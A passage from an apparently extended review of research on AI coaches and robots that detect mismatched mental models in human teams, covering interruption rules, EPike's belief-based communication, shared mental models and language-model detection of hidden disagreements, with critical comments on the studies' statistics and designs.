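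Seo and Unhelkar tested BTIL on recordings of 33 people, each paired with a program in the role of Rob. They also used a second game, Cleanup, in which each bag of rubbish needs only one person to carry it, so teammates do better by choosing different bags. The players clicked on their target as they went along. The table shows how often BTIL identified the wrong target.

| Share of recorded targets that BTIL was given | Errors in Movers | Errors in Cleanup |
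|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 42% |
| Baseline that assumes random behaviour | 72% | 77% |

BTIL did far better than the baseline even with few labels. However, the game let players pick up only the box they had clicked on, which made their behaviour easier to interpret than ordinary work. Surgeons would not stop to click on what they intend to do next, so somebody would have to label their recordings afterwards.

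### When an interruption is worth its cost

A coach that can infer people's targets still has to decide whether to say anything. Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, proposed a rule that compares two predictions. One is how well the team will do from situation s with the targets its members seem to have now, written g(x̂ | s). The other is how well it would do with the best combination of targets, g(x* | s). The coach interrupts when

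g(x* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ

where c is the cost of an interruption and δ is an extra margin that discourages interruptions with little to gain.

In a later experiment with Movers, c was 1 time step and δ was 5, so the coach interrupted only if the expected saving was more than 6 steps. Suppose Alice and Rob are heading for different boxes and will probably need another 60 steps to finish. If they could finish in 50 by both going to the nearest box, the expected saving is 10 steps, and the coach interrupts. If Rob is likely to notice Alice soon and follow her, the expected saving might be 4 steps, and the coach stays silent.

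This rule detects inefficient plans rather than disagreements. If Alice and Rob agree on a distant box when a closer one would save 10 steps, the coach interrupts them. The coach can leave a disagreement alone if correcting it would gain little. This is an advantage over the 2021 method, which reported every difference between mental models, whatever its consequences.

The coach's rule takes the most probable targets and treats them as certain, whereas the helicopter pilots' STEAM system weighted the harm of staying silent by its probability. Suppose that Rob is definitely going to box A, and the coach estimates a 40% chance that Alice is going to box C, 35% to box A and 25% to box B. If a mismatch would waste 10 steps, the basic rule makes the coach interrupt because C is Alice's most likely target, even though the coach's own estimate gives a 60% chance that she is going to a different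 box.

Seo and colleagues tried two alternatives. In the first, the coach interrupts only if its confidence in its estimate exceeds a set level. With that level at 50%, the coach would stay silent in this example. In the second, the coach adds up the probabilities of all the cases in which the rule would have it interrupt, and interrupts if the total exceeds 50%. Here the total is 65%, so the coach would interrupt.

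Seo and colleagues tested these versions in four simulated tasks, with programs as the team members. The coach identified the members' targets more than 80% of the time in two tasks and about 60% of the time in the other two. With a suitable margin, it improved the teams' performance in all four tasks with relatively few interruptions. No version was consistently the best, so they recommend choosing one by simulating the team. The simulated team members always followed the coach's advice, which people would not always do.

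The penalty for interrupting is also simple. In Movers and Cleanup, it is one time step for every interruption, whether or not the interruption is justified. The two rescue tasks have no penalty, because Seo and colleagues found no clear way to compare a pause with a life saved. A constant penalty leaves out the possibility that a needless interruption will make people less willing to listen to the next one. In an operating room, the harm from an interruption would also depend on its timing, since a message that is harmless while the team waits for a drug to take effect could be dangerous while the surgeon is stitching an artery.

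### Tests with human players

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, turned the method into a coach that people could use and tested it in two experiments. In the first, which provided training data, forty people played Movers and a rescue game called Flood, producing 160 recorded rounds of each game. The coach learned from these rounds with 30% of the players' targets labelled.

The second was a randomised trial of people recruited online, with 30 in each group. Each team consisted of one person and one programmed robot, so the trial did not test the coach on two people who misunderstood each other. The person and the robot could not communicate, and each could see only part of the map, while the coach could see all of it.

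In Flood, the player and the robot operate a police car and a fire engine and have 30 time steps to save seven people. Either vehicle can save the one person at City Hall or the two at the campsite, but the two vehicles have to repair a bridge together to reach the four at the mall. The best plan therefore sometimes requires them to split up.

When the coach intervened, the game paused and a message recommended a target, circled in red. The player had to click "Confirm" to continue but did not have to follow the advice. When the coach updated its estimate of the player's target, it therefore assumed a 90% chance that the player would accept the advice. In Flood, where interruptions carried no penalty, the coach intervened if it calculated that doing so would save more than a tenth of a person on average.

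| | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the coach | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average score with the coach | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average number of interruptions | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of the coach, out of 5 | 3.81 | 3.28 |
| Positive responses about the coach | 77.8% | 57.8% |

The Movers score is 150 minus the number of steps taken, minus one for each interruption, so the coached teams' gain was equivalent to taking about 12 fewer steps, even after the deductions for interruptions. In Flood, coached teams saved 0.8 more people on average.

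Seo and colleagues report that both differences were statistically significant, with p < 0.001 for Movers and p < 0.01 for Flood. These values look too small for a comparison of two groups of 30 people. Given the reported variation in scores, an ordinary t-test would give p-values of about 0.007 for Movers and 0.06 for Flood. The published values would fit a test that counted each person's three scored rounds separately, as 90 results per group. If so, the test overstated the certainty. The evidence for an improvement in Movers is still fairly strong, but the result for Flood is less certain.

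It is also unclear why the coach helped. Coached players received advice based on a view of the whole map, while uncoached players received no messages, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra information and not from detecting a misalignment. A third group that received equally well-informed advice at random moments would have helped separate the two. The trial also does not measure how many interruptions followed a correct inference about the player's target.

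Seo and colleagues tested the coach's model of the players by giving simulated players a target and checking whether they completed the corresponding task within 20 steps. They succeeded 79% of the time in Movers, but only 58% in Flood and 38% when the target was the campsite. In most failures, the player wandered without completing any task. The success rate was highest, at 99.6%, when the target was the truck in Movers, because a person carrying a box is almost always going there, while a person with empty hands could be heading for any of three boxes.

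The players generally found the coach useful, but less so in Flood. There, the question about whether its suggestions were timely was the only one that didn't get more positive answers than negative ones. One player complained that a suggestion had come "a bit late" and wasted a few moves. In that game, a coach that waits for clear evidence of a player's target may not speak until the player has driven most of the way there. Coached players scored higher than uncoached players but did not rate their team as significantly more fluent.

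### A different plan, a slip or a good reason

All these methods assume that people's actions reveal what they have in mind. Suppose again that the scrub nurse wants sutures and the circulating nurse heads for the storage area where the scalpels are.

If the circulating nurse misheard the request and is going for a scalpel, the 2021 method works as intended. But it is limited to the possibilities its designers listed, like a recogniser with a plan library, so it could not detect that the nurse had gone for a clamp, which is not on the list. It also misses a mistake that both nurses share, as the helicopter pilots' monitors do.

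The nurse may instead know that the team needs sutures and turn the wrong way out of habit. Because the policies are probabilistic, the method can recover from this slip. With the figures from the worked case, one step towards the storage area gives a 78% probability that the nurse has a scalpel in mind. One step back towards the cabinet returns the estimate to 50%, and a second raises the probability of sutures to 78%. The coach might raise a false alarm after the first step, but would withdraw it two steps later.

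Some slips cannot be undone. A trainee might mean to give protamine gradually but accidentally inject the whole dose. In the simulation, trainees gave the whole dose at once only if they believed that this was the plan, so the method would infer a misunderstanding, and nothing the trainee did afterwards would change that. An immediate warning would still be useful, since the patient is in danger either way. But a review based on the coach's conclusion would teach the trainee a rule they already knew, when the problem might be the design of the syringe. Seo and colleagues recognise in the 2023 paper that poor execution can also cause bad coordination, but focus on people's mental states.

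The hardest case is when the nurse has a good reason that the coach cannot detect. Suppose the cabinet has run out of sutures, and the nurse knows that there are more next door. The coach's model doesn't allow for an empty cabinet, so it attributes the nurse's behaviour to a different mental model. A nurse who went the wrong way by accident would soon turn round, but one with a good reason would keep walking, and with each step the coach would assign a higher probability to a misunderstanding. Socratic would then recommend the cabinet, because its estimate of the best plan also depends on the sutures being there.

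The experiments could not reveal this weakness, because the coach could see everything in the games that mattered to the players' decisions. The experiments tested the reverse situation, in which the coach could see something that the player could not. For example, a player might drive to City Hall without knowing that the robot had already saved the person there. This is reasonable given what the player knows, and the coach is right to interrupt.

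*Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) addresses part of the problem with a newer program, DTIL, which learns how people act based on what they can see, whereas BTIL assumes that they see everything. In tests with simulated teams, DTIL identified the current task correctly between 57% and 78% of the time. It can handle larger and more complex settings than BTIL, but BTIL was more accurate in Movers, at about 90%. Neither program can account for something that only the person sees, and both need a complete list of possible targets in advance.

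Better sensing could fill some of these gaps. According to MRCAS Lab's *An AI Coach for Enhancing Teamwork in the Cardiac Operating Room*, the surgical version would draw on several kinds of sensor and explain its feedback. Unlike a bare recommendation, an explanation such as "You seem to be fetching a scalpel" would let the nurse correct the coach.

The coach could also listen to what the team says. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments*, Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues (2025) had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 24 conversations between a surgeon, an anaesthetist and the operator of the heart-lung machine, half of them containing a misalignment. They removed four that experts found unrealistic and one whose label the experts disputed. Claude and GPT-4o, another model from 2024, then correctly identified which of the remaining 19 contained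 a misalignment.

This was an easy test, because one of the models had written the conversations and the researchers had removed the disputed case. The models were much worse at judging how serious a misalignment was. Claude rated three of the nine cases correctly, and GPT-4o rated five. Dias and colleagues suggest that a coach could call for a "safety-pause" when it detects a serious misalignment. A coach that misjudged seriousness would stop an operation unnecessarily or let a dangerous misunderstanding continue.

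## A robot that chooses between telling, asking and adapting

The surgical coach could only decide whether to interrupt, but a robot with its own job on the team can also fix a mismatch by changing what it does. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) describes EPike, a program that chooses between explaining something to its partner, announcing a plan, asking a question and silently adapting. EPike builds on an earlier program, Pike, which assumed that both partners knew the same set of workable plans. The experiments paired EPike with other programs, not people.

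In the paper's running example, a robot and a human prepare a drink. The robot fetches a mug or a glass, and the human brews coffee or takes orange juice from the fridge. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass. The robot knows this rule, but the human thinks either drink can go in either container, and so still expects plans the robot has ruled out.

### Beliefs about what is possible

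The infantry squad's robot tried to work out which plan the soldiers were following. EPike also tracks which plans each partner thinks would work. It uses a variant of epistemic logic (a formal logic of knowledge and belief) in which beliefs can be false and can change.

EPike represents each way the task might be as a "world", which is a list of constraints on the plan. The example needs two:

- In world 1 the pairing rule holds, which leaves two plans: coffee in the mug or juice in the glass.
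- In world 2 there is no such rule, so all four combinations would work, and the robot does not believe in the rule either.

EPike then ranks the worlds by how plausible each partner finds them. The robot considers only world 1 possible. The human finds world 2 more plausible but has not ruled out world 1. This ranking gives the robot beliefs at three levels:

1. the robot believes that the rule holds;
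2. the robot believes that the human does not believe in the rule;
3. the robot believes that the human thinks the robot doesn't believe in it either.

The third belief means that the robot can't expect the human to raise the subject, because the human thinks they agree, as Clark and his son did with the shell.

New actions add constraints to the worlds. If the robot fetches the mug, only coffee is possible in the robot's world (world 1), but juice is still possible in the human's (world 2).

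An explanation helps the human rule out possible worlds. When the robot says that coffee must go in the mug, the human can discard world 2, in which the robot doesn't believe this, and is left with world 1. This can fail if the human distrusts the robot, which EPike can represent, for instance, by adding a third world in which the robot believes the rule but is mistaken. If the human finds that world more plausible than world 1, the explanation changes what the human believes about the robot but not what they believe about the drinks.

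Announcing "Let's have coffee" adds coffee to both worlds. The human is still wrong about the rule, but the mistake no longer matters because the robot will bring the mug. EPike treats an announced intention as settled for both partners. In practice, people may not go along with the announcement. Some volunteers in AtomicOrchid ignored the agent.

The partner's actions are evidence too, since EPike assumes that agents only do what they think will work. For example, the robot may think the human probably knows the rule, while keeping open the less plausible possibility that the human doesn't. If the robot brings the mug and the human takes the juice, only the human not knowing the rule explains that choice. This mismatch signal lets the robot repair its model without asking anyone, but too late to save the drink.

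### How the search compares the options

EPike chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on those that matter most to the decision. For each move the robot could make, the search does the following:

1. It finds every world that might be the true one after the move and goes by the worst case.
2. It predicts what each partner would do next, given that partner's own beliefs.
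3. It scores the result by what would really happen. A failed task scores 0. A completed task scores 1, and so does getting through the next three physical actions without failing.
4. It multiplies the score by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for announcing an intention. Physical actions and waiting carry no penalty.

Zhang and Williams give no scores for the drink example, but their rules imply the following if the human accepts explanations and has no preference between the drinks.

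| Robot's move | Score if the human can go first | Score if the robot must fetch the container first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fetch the matching container | 1.00 | 0 |
| Explain the pairing rule | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Announce coffee | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fetch the mug without a word | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first column, staying silent scores highest because the robot can match whatever the human chooses, even though the human never learns the rule. In the second column, waiting scores 0 because each partner would wait for the other, so the robot explains the rule.

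The score for fetching the mug depends on both the human's and the robot's points of view. Coffee and juice look equally good to the human, so the search gives each a 50% chance, although the robot knows that juice would ruin the plan. After the robot fetches the mug, the score is 0.5 if the human chooses before the robot explains the rule, and 0.9 if the robot explains it first. The search treats these as equally likely, so fetching the mug scores the average, 0.7.

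Asking is useful when the robot's knowledge is incomplete. In another version of the example, the human has already decided on a drink, but the robot doesn't know which. If the human can go first, the robot can again wait to see what the human does. If the robot has to go first, waiting would stall the task and guessing could ruin it, so asking, at 0.9, is the best move. Explaining the pairing rule would not tell the robot which drink the human wants.

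The robot can also resolve the problem by acting instead of speaking. Suppose both partners know the pairing rule, but only the robot knows that it can't reach the glass. If it fetches the mug first, the human will see that the drink has to be coffee. If the human must choose first, waiting scores only 0.5 because the human may pick juice, so the robot should explain the problem at once. In the paper's version, the human has already taken the juice, so the robot can only explain why the task has failed.

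So the robot does better to stay silent when it has a compatible response to each of the partner's likely moves, or when its own action will make the plan clear. With these penalties, an explanation that guarantees success is worth giving only if the chance of failure without it is more than 10%. STEAM's helicopter pilots similarly weighed the penalty for sending a message against the risk of miscoordination, but they did so under a general duty to keep teammates informed.

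EPike avoids surprising its partner when it can. Any action that would force the partner to revise a belief scores 0, so the robot explains an unexpected move before making it. However, the search looks only three physical actions ahead, so the robot may not mention a later conflict, even if an early warning would have made the conflict easier to avoid. The penalties are also the same whether the partner is idle or busy, although Zhang and Williams say designers may change them to suit the application.

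### Tests with two programs

Zhang and Williams tested EPike on variations of the drink example, word puzzles, search-and-rescue tasks and randomly generated sequences of actions. Each run paired two copies of EPike or two copies of their own simplified version of Pike, which assumes that its partner shares its beliefs. A copy of EPike is an unusually predictable partner for EPike because it reasons in the way the search assumes, and a person might not reason that way.

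They ran each handmade case 20 times without a time limit. In the random tasks, the partners disagreed about up to three constraints, and the researchers varied how long the search could run before each move. They report the success rates only in charts, without exact figures. On the random tasks, EPike succeeded more often than Pike when it had enough time, and it failed less often at every time limit. Extra time helped most on the larger tasks.

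Some runs neither succeeded nor failed, because both partners stopped acting. Zhang and Williams give three possible causes: the search ran out of time before finding a good move, EPike concluded that the task was bound to fail, or it wrongly predicted that its partner would act. They suggest letting the robot take the next best action after a long wait. They prefer EPike's caution to Pike's tendency to rush into mistakes, but in a rescue, stopping may do as much harm as going the wrong way.

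Pike is also an easy baseline to beat when beliefs differ, since it cannot represent the difference. Zhang and Williams did not compare EPike with a robot that explains every constraint at the start. That comparison would have shown how much EPike gains by choosing when to speak.

In the timing tests, the search ran 500 simulations before each move. Computing time rose with the size of the task, and rose steeply with the number of constraints the partners disagreed about. Each disputed constraint can be present or absent, so three allow up to eight worlds and ten allow up to 1,024. Pike was always faster than the search, but only slightly when the partners had the same beliefs.

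### Larger teams and unlisted beliefs

The number of nested beliefs grows quickly with team size, which could make them impractical to track. Two partners have two beliefs of the form "A thinks that B thinks", but five people have 20 and ten have 90. At the next level ("A thinks that B thinks that C thinks"), the numbers are 2, 80 and 810. EPike doesn't have to store these beliefs separately, but it needs enough worlds to distinguish the ones that matter.

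Zhang and Williams reply that there is "no theoretical barrier" to using the method with more agents. The logic does extend to more agents, but that does not show that a robot could finish the search in time to be useful. They also made the program faster by reusing earlier calculations and skipping messages that could not outscore a silent move.

Another objection is that designers must specify the possible beliefs in advance. EPike starts with a list of worlds and each partner's ranking of them. The true situation has to be on the list, so someone would have had to think of a blocked east corridor before the hospital robot's search began. The partners may disagree only about the listed constraints and must agree about everything else, such as the order of the steps. EPike also assumes that both partners see every action, but the hospital robot missed the captain's wave.

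Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans* (2024), addresses the problem of unseen actions. It introduces TARS, a coordinator that watches a team from outside, assigns probabilities to what the members might believe, and intervenes only when the team's risk of failure exceeds a set limit. MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes a coordinator of this kind, which DARPA funded in part through ASIST. In a 3D simulation of the drink task, the coordinator told a robot running EPike which drink the human intended to have, so that the robot would fetch the right container.

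The coordinator still chooses from a given set of possible beliefs. According to MIT AeroAstro, the group hopes to use machine learning to generate new possibilities during a task, represent richer plans and reduce the computation required. Adding possibilities makes it harder to reduce computation, because the search has more to consider.

### Robots that share a record

In 2017, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and others proposed a broader kind of explicit shared mental model for robots. Their framework records what each teammate can do, knows, intends and is responsible for, and how tired or overloaded they are. General rules keep the record current. For example, if one teammate proposes a goal and another accepts it, the rules record that both believe the second has that goal. These rules update the model directly, whereas EPike predicts a partner's next move by searching through possibilities.

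A robot that records workload has a reason to stay silent that EPike lacks. In the framework's hypothetical emergency, a robot needs a paramedic to treat a casualty. The robot has information that the paramedic is hot and tired, so it arranges for a second robot to carry the supplies instead. Without the shared model, the paramedic has to ask about the supplies and then wait while the robots look for them.

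The robots can synchronise their records directly, but they can only estimate what a person believes. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues tested human-robot teams in which the robots had shared mental models. *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, reports that the models improved the teams' performance and efficiency. The robots in that test did not start conversations with their human teammates, so at least some of the benefit may have come from better coordination between the robots rather than insight into what the person believed.

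Edgar and colleagues went on to test whether the robots should speak up. Each participant worked with two simulated robots on a spaceship whose power tubes kept breaking down. The person had to switch a damaged tube off before a robot could repair it, and then switch it on again. If nobody repaired the tube within 90 seconds, it was lost. Meanwhile, the person also had to record geological reports from a rover. All the robots had a shared mental model, but they behaved in one of three ways:

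- reactive robots patrolled silently and gave information only when the person asked;
- active robots also told the person about damaged tubes;
- proactive robots told the person, offered to make repairs and gave reminders about unfinished steps.

The robots recorded what they had told the person and when. If one robot reported a damaged tube and the other passed the tube 15 seconds later, the second assumed that the person already knew and said nothing. After 35 seconds, or if the tube was close to failing, it would repeat the warning. This method takes much less computation than EPike's to avoid redundant messages, but it assumes that a person knows whatever they have been told. A person listening to the rover might have missed the first warning.

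Teams with proactive robots performed better and more efficiently than teams with reactive ones. Measurements of participants' pupils also indicated a lower mental workload. In the earlier experiment with the robot Mary, proactive help had not lowered the workload that volunteers reported. The robots on the spaceship took over some of the remembering, which may explain the difference. The spaceship experiment tested the value of speaking up, but it did not test whether a robot could recognise a new plan, because the goal of keeping the ship running never changed.

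### Messages as evidence of who is doing what

EPike assumes that a message means exactly what it says. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, instead treat messages as uncertain evidence about who is doing which task. They tested this with pairs of programs in Overcooked, a cooking simulation in which new orders arrive while the cooks are working. Each program estimates the probability of every possible division of the work:

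P(division | history) ∝ P(division) × P(actions | division) × P(messages | division)

The last two terms are products over everything the program has seen and heard so far. A language model supplies the probability of each message.

Suppose a robot cook considers its partner equally likely to be making the salad or the burger. The partner says, "I'll make the burger", which is nine times more likely if the partner is making the burger than if they are making the salad. The probability of the burger rises to 90%. The partner then chops lettuce twice, and each chop is three times more likely if they are making the salad. The two chops cancel the effect of the statement, and the probability of the burger returns to 50%.

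The cook sends a message when its uncertainty, measured as entropy, reaches 70% of the maximum. With two possible divisions of the work, this happens when its confidence in the more likely one falls to about 81% or less. In this example it would stay silent after hearing about the burger but speak after the first chop, which lowers its confidence to 75%. Its message states who it thinks is doing what, which gives the partner evidence too.

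Communicating made little difference to how well the programs did when they could see the whole kitchen. When each could see only its own half and a shared counter, the programs that communicated finished 18 time steps sooner on average. By the paper's measure of relative speed, those that did not communicate took about 59% longer. A language model that chose its actions directly did not complete the tasks in any of the set-ups, though that result depends on the model and its instructions. The experiment was small, with six runs for each combination of settings and no more than three orders per run, and sending messages carried no penalty.

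Groholski and colleagues acknowledge that their programs cannot ask questions, negotiate or repair misunderstandings, and that the rule for speaking may not account for what a partner already knows. EPike speaks when its partner's mistaken belief could make the task fail, but these programs speak only when they are unsure themselves. A program that is confident but wrong will therefore say nothing. The hospital robot was initially 95% confident that the team was still in the east wing, so it would have stayed silent under this rule.

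## Finding unspoken disagreement in team conversation

People who wrongly believe they agree have no reason to discuss the matter, so an agent listening to them may hear a friendly, efficient conversation while two team members pursue different plans. In 2026, several research groups used language models to look for such disagreements in what people say.

### Two people on a watchtower

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, recorded 20 pairs of people searching for targets in a video game. The two partners stood on the same virtual tower and talked over an audio link. The Spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The Photographer had better binoculars but had to learn from the Spotter what to look for. Every pair searched four scenes (police work, mountain rescue, beach patrol and poaching) for eight minutes each.

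The researchers sorted the differences between the two people's mental models into four types. The examples are theirs.

| Discrepancy | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One member believes something and another believes the opposite | The team leader expects the east wing to collapse in half an hour, but the safety officer thinks it will stand for two hours |
| Omission | One member's mental model lacks something that another member believes | A specialist knows that a chemical spill calls for special gear, but the team leader does not |
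| False belief | A belief conflicts with established facts | The navigator places missing hikers three miles to the north, but they are three miles to the south |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms the belief or refutes it | A searcher reports tapping sounds from the northwest, but no beacon or teammate backs this up |

An agent needs an independent source of facts to recognise a false belief. Without one, it can still notice that the leader and the safety officer disagree about the east wing, but it can't tell which of them is right.

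Kowalyshyn and Scheutz argue that the harm from each type depends on the situation. Contradictions matter most when people have to act together at once, and false beliefs matter most when somebody is already acting on them. Omissions do the most damage when an action cannot be undone, as when an anaesthetist gives a whole dose of protamine without knowing that it should be given slowly.

### How a language model annotated the conversations

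A language model helped transcribe the recordings, and people checked the transcripts. Another language model then went through each conversation and updated a record for each person of what they believed, wanted and had committed to do. Comparing the two records revealed discrepancies.

Comparing records of what each teammate believes works best when people state their differences. Suppose the Spotter says that the target is beside the water tower, and the Photographer replies, "Got it", while looking at a different water tower. Both records contain the belief that the Photographer has found the right place, and a model that reads only the transcript has no evidence that it is false. One of the pairs did become confused about whether they were looking at the same water tower.

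Kowalyshyn and Scheutz report that their annotating model matched human annotators at updating mental models. Their related study, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2026), gives reason for caution. They tested three language models on six conversations between a searcher inside a building and a remote director with an incomplete map. They compared the models' annotations, made without the video from the searcher's head camera, with those of people who had seen the video.

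All three models produced coherent accounts of what the two people believed, but the accounts often did not fit the surroundings. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the most discrepancies in every conversation, with up to 745 in one. People who worked without the video also made mistakes, but they rarely added unsupported beliefs.

Another language model made the comparison, and it also made mistakes. When the researchers checked its work on one conversation, it had correctly judged 73–88% of the items in the models' annotations but only 52% of the items in people's annotations. The watchtower conversations may have been easier to annotate because both people stood in the same place. Even so, some of the discrepancies in the watchtower study are probably the annotating model's errors.

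### What the earlier scenes predicted

The model detected 1,447 discrepancies in the watchtower conversations, between 44 and 176 per team. The average was 18 per scene, or one every 27 seconds, so an agent that mentioned each of them would leave the pair little time to talk.

Omissions were by far the most common type. The task probably explains part of this, because the Spotter starts with descriptions that the Photographer lacks. Many omissions may be harmless. In the theory of SharedPlans, Kate can cook dinner with Dan without knowing how he makes lasagna. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also note that a team can tolerate omissions if its members can share knowledge on demand.

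The researchers then averaged each team's number of discrepancies in the first three scenes and used the average to predict the number in the fourth. The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers was 0.56 (p = 0.01), so the earlier scenes accounted for about 31% of the variation between teams in the last one.

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz warn that stable differences between teams could produce this correlation. If one pair has about 10 discrepancies in every scene and another has about 40, the average count from the first three scenes will predict the fourth scene's count well, even if nothing in the earlier scenes affected it. A talkative pair might also have a higher count because it gives the annotating model more statements to compare.

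The prediction is of how many discrepancies a team will have, not when its plan will change. Team 6 had many discrepancies in the first two scenes, far fewer in the third and many again in the fourth. Its average was reasonably close to the fourth scene's count but could not have been used to predict the sudden improvement in the third. The researchers also ignored timing within scenes, so the totals don't show whether discrepancies became more common after fog or white noise disrupted each scene, about five and a half minutes in.

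There is little evidence that the discrepancies affected how well the pairs did. The researchers compared two teams. The one with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 points for identifying targets, and the other scored 5. They call this a strong correlation, but two teams are too few to establish one. They describe all their analyses as exploratory.

### Disagreement behind a "yes"

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) examines conversations that end in apparent agreement. In its opening example, a technical lead asks an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some software, and the engineer says yes. The lead means the client's old Torch software, but a week later the engineer turns out to have studied PyTorch, its modern successor. Nobody hesitated or objected, so the transcript contains no sign of the misunderstanding.

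Asking the two whether they agree would not have helped, because both would have said yes. Liu and colleagues instead have a language model write multiple-choice questions about what the agreement meant. The method has three steps:

1. The model reads the transcript and, where available, a short public profile of each person.
2. It writes questions about points on which the people seem to agree but might have different things in mind.
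3. Each person answers alone, and different answers suggest a hidden disagreement.

A question for the engineer and the lead might be "Which software will you be debugging?", with both versions of Torch among the options. The same approach would have exposed the disagreement between Clark and his son about the shell. The model only has to identify where people might differ, and their answers show whether they do.

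To create test conversations with known disagreements, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of coworkers, give them two to four conflicting assumptions, and write a meeting in which neither person reveals the conflict. The test set contained 300 such meetings. Another language model answered the questions on behalf of each invented person. GPT-5.4 then rejected questions if the answers differed because the question was poorly worded, if the meeting had already aired the disagreement, or if an earlier question had covered it.

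The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Asked to list disagreements | Writes multiple-choice questions | Writes questions and knows each person's private goals and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |
| IoA-Prober-8B | – | 51.8 | – |

Liu and colleagues trained IoA-Prober-8B, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B, to write these questions. It did about as well as GPT-5.4, with no statistically significant difference between them.

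The last column shows that the models were missing the private goals and assumptions. Qwen3-8B did far better with this information than GPT-5.4 did without it. Newer models may make better guesses about what people leave unsaid, but some transcripts contain no basis for a guess. In one invented meeting, two colleagues agree on an "internal pilot" of an investment strategy, but one means a simulated portfolio and the other means investing the firm's money. IoA-Prober-8B missed the disagreement, and Liu and colleagues point out that the transcript contains no evidence either way.

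IoA-Prober-8B did better with a meeting between Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, who agree to "refresh the graph" behind a system for detecting insider trading. Nina wants to rerun the existing software on cleaner data, but Leo plans to change how the software builds the graph, which could alter the product. IoA-Prober-8B found this disagreement and three others with five questions. GPT-5.4 asked twelve questions and was credited with none of the four, although three of its questions revealed other disagreements.

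GPT-5.4 wrote the test meetings and judged the questions, and programs played the participants, so these scores may not carry over to people. Liu and colleagues therefore also studied real meetings.

### Eighteen real meetings

The researchers recruited 43 people from 18 working meetings. The meetings were mostly about research or software and lasted 35 minutes on average. Three models each wrote a set of questions about every meeting. Each participant answered the questions alone, without knowing which model had written which set. Participants then saw where their answers differed and judged whether each difference was a genuine disagreement that the meeting had left unresolved.

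IoA-Prober-8B found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the original Qwen3-8B. These figures count a disagreement if at least one participant accepted it as genuine. IoA-Prober-8B's average falls to 1.89 if a majority must accept it, and to 1.22 if everyone must. Liu and colleagues prefer the loosest rule because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the problem. But a multiple-choice question can make people take a position on something they had never considered, which may then look like a disagreement they had all along.

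Liu and colleagues classified the disagreements found by all three models. The examples in this table are invented.

| What people differed about | Share | Example from a hospital search |
|---|---|---|
| The standard for success | 32% | "Clearing" a room means looking inside, or opening every cupboard |
| The method | 21% | Casualties leave by the stairs, or by the lift |
| The meaning of a term | 18% | A "critical" casualty is unconscious, or bleeding heavily |
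| What the task includes | 16% | The east wing includes its basement, or does not |
| What everyone already knows | 8% | One person assumes that the others know the power is off |
| Which particular thing they mean | 3% | "The staircase" is the north one, or the south one |
| Other | 3% | |

More than two-thirds of the differences are over the standard, method or extent of the task. These can leave people with different plans even when everyone understands every word, so an agent that checked only for ambiguous terms would miss most of them. In the synthetic meetings, GPT-5.4's F1 score fell from 49.5 to 9.7 when it first had to pick out the most ambiguous expressions.

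The study of real meetings did not follow what people did afterwards, so it is unclear how many of these disagreements would have caused trouble. The researchers did measure results for teams of programs, including in a test where each program held different information and the team had to reach a decision. Teams of Qwen3-8B programs were right 24.6% of the time after a normal discussion, 26.2% after looking for their own hidden disagreements, and 35.4% after answering IoA-Prober-8B's questions and discussing the differences. Questions written by the untrained Qwen3-8B prompted extra discussion just as often but raised the score only to 27.7%, so the improvement came mainly from asking about the right things.

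### Deciding when to interrupt

Liu and colleagues asked their questions after the meeting, but an agent working alongside people has to decide during the conversation whether to interrupt. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, August 2026) used old recordings of people doing the Map Task to test a way of making that decision. In this task, one person describes a route to another, but their maps differ slightly. A landmark may have another name on the second map, be missing from it, or appear twice on only one of the maps.

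Duplicated landmarks cause particular trouble. Suppose the speaker's map has two wheat fields and the listener's has only the southern one. The speaker says, "Go round the wheat field", meaning the northern one. The listener says "Right" and draws the line around the southern one. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025), by Li, Gatt and Poesio, covers about 13,000 annotated references to landmarks in these recordings. Full misunderstandings were rare, but duplicated landmarks repeatedly led people to interpret a reference differently while appearing to agree.

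For each reference, Zhu and colleagues record four beliefs:

- which landmark the speaker means;
- which landmark the listener thinks the speaker means;
- which landmark the speaker thinks the listener has understood;
- which landmark the listener thinks the speaker has in mind.

In the wheat-field example, the speaker means the northern field and believes the listener has understood this. The listener chose the southern field and believes the speaker meant it. Neither has noticed that their interpretations differ. The first two beliefs came from the existing annotations, and GPT-5 inferred the other two.

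Zhu and colleagues turn these beliefs into a score for the risk of carrying on without a question:

risk = 0.15 × uncertainty + 0.20 × contradiction + 0.30 × hazard + 0.35 × conflict

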